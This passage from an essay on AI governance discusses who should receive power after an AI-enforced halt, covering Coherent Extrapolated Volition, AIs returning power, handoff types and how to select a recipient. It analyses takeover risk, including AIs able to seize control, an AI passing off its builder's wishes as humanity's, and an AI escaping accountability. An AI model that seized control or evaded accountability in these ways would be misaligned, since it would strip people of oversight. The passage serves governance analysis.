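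Any new body also has to persuade people that its rules will hold. Bostrom makes a related point in arguing for established property rights, which may be sturdier than an untested scheme designed for AGI. An assembly could partly address this problem by keeping its task narrow. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* recounts that states first gave up their vetoes in technical unions with limited authority. States might therefore accept majority voting in a body that only runs chip inspections, though they wouldn't accept it in a world parliament.

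### An AI that acts on humanity's wishes

Goertzel's Nanny was supposed to hand control to a more intelligent AI, which raises the question of whose wishes that AI should follow. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that such an AI should work out what everyone would want if they understood more, and act on that.

He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would ask for that box if he knew, so giving him box A isn't really helping him. The AI would apply the same reasoning to all of humanity by estimating what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.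 If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should fail visibly and safely.

Yudkowsky intended this AI's rule to be temporary. Its first task could be to write its own replacement, which might be a legislature or a constitution. The AI would therefore resemble a constitutional convention that includes everyone alive.

The paper sets unusually strict rules for the programmers who build the AI. They deserve no larger say than anyone else, and Yudkowsky counts any change they make to the running system as taking over the world. They may not tell the AI to follow people they consider wise, since that would be "taking over the world by proxy". They may, however, refuse to go on, or appoint a Last Judge who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This veto also needs limits, because somebody who keeps rejecting outcomes will eventually get one they like. Yudkowsky would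 allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).

In theory, this recipient is as independent of the holder as any could be, but the holder would build it. Other people would have great difficulty telling whether the AI had correctly worked out humanity's wishes or had learned to present the holder's wishes as humanity's. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the idea, Yudkowsky reserves it for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Nobody is close to that, and anyone who was might no longer need a halt.

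Its legitimacy is also doubtful. A prediction that people would agree isn't the same as their agreement, and Yudkowsky himself denies that the AI would have any moral authority. He suggests that the AI might be right to stay silent when people disagree with it, so that they learn to think for themselves. That silence would make the AI very hard to hold to account. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that a selfish majority might vote to exclude a kinder minority, and sees no way to rule this out without imposing his own values.

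An essay from Forethought argues instead for handing decisions to AIs that reflect well on moral questions, because they would be more likely than people to find the right answers. If the AIs are right but people can't tell, people would still have to take the halt on trust.

### AIs that hand power back

Some writers have recently suggested that an AI given authority might return it. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) gives four reasons why it might:

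- The AIs could conclude that people were wrong to hand over decisions, perhaps because too few people had agreed or because the danger was smaller than it had seemed.
- They could finish a limited task, such as ending the acute risk period, and step back before the next one.
- They could find that going further would require abilities they couldn't make trustworthy.
- They could discover that their own values were wrong and still be honest enough to hand back control.

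The last reason is the most surprising and the least dependable, because it relies on an AI whose values have gone wrong in every respect except the one that matters at that moment. The second reason fits a halt best. All four are conjectures about AIs that don't exist yet.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *decision handoff*, AIs in practice decide how society is run. In a *trust handoff*, AIs have become capable and powerful enough that they could plausibly take over if they tried. AIs that return decisions to people may still be able to take over. People would then have their old roles back but would depend on the AIs' restraint, and the AIs would still hold the power by the standard for relinquishment.

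Somebody would also have to be able to take the decisions back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* advises people not to dismantle their institutions in the meantime. A commenter thought this too weak, because officials who only review an AI's proposals will gradually lose the ability to produce their own, and their reviews may sound competent long afterwards. A council waiting to take over the halt would have the same problem after eight years of reading reports, so it should run some inspections itself from the beginning.

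### The selection problem

A holder that picks the recipient can pick a friendly one without bribing or threatening anybody, though it also has a respectable reason to choose, since it probably knows the candidates better than anyone. The American government decided which civil society groups attended the San Francisco conference, and according to van der Merwe and Hadshar it left out both isolationists and supporters of world government. The groups that came won a commission on human rights, but the governments ignored them on the veto. A holder that chose who attended a convention could expect the attendees to be similarly agreeable.

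Founders can prevent this by naming the recipient before the intervention, but the recipient may have changed or disappeared by the time power is due to be handed back. The UN Charter names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members of the Security Council. The Chinese government that signed it lost the mainland within five years but kept the seat until 1971. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Russia took over its seat.

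If a named recipient has a 4 percent chance each year of collapsing or being captured, the chance of either happening within eight years is 28 percent. With three named recipients whose risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is only about 2 percent. The risks wouldn't be independent, because the holder would know all three names and have eight years to befriend their leaders.

**Naming the recipient beforehand** nevertheless has large advantages. The recipient can hire staff, run inspections and receive some of the keys to the AI early. Other governments can object while their objections still matter, and can see if the holder starts undermining the recipient.

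**Naming only a procedure** gives the holder less opportunity to target the recipient in advance. For example, the mandate could require a council, on which the holder has no vote, to choose a recipient by a two-thirds majority two years before the deadline. If members appointed their delegates only a few months before the vote, the holder would have little time to influence them. But the recipient would have just two years to learn the job, and the council might fail to agree. The governments that oversee Bosnia's High Representative have struggled even to fill an existing post.

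**Leaving the choice open** is the easiest way to get an agreement signed, and it lets people use what they learn during the halt. This is also MacAskill and Hadshar's reason for making their project's arrangements temporary. Leaving the choice open works if other countries can still refuse the holder's preferred candidate when the choice is made. If they can't, the holder will choose, and may well conclude that no candidate is ready.

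The best arrangement is probably to name a recipient and set a procedure for replacing it. The named body would start training at once and take over on the deadline unless the council had chosen another. If the council deadlocked, the named recipient would still take over, so the holder would gain nothing by causing a deadlock. The council could replace a recipient that had collapsed or fallen under the holder's influence.

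The holder might still have a legitimate objection, for instance that the recipient has no engineers who can run the AI. Yudkowsky's rule about steering wheels and off switches suggests letting the holder object once, to an independent panel, on the ground that the recipient can't enforce the halt, but never letting it propose a candidate. If it could keep objecting, it would in effect be choosing the recipient.
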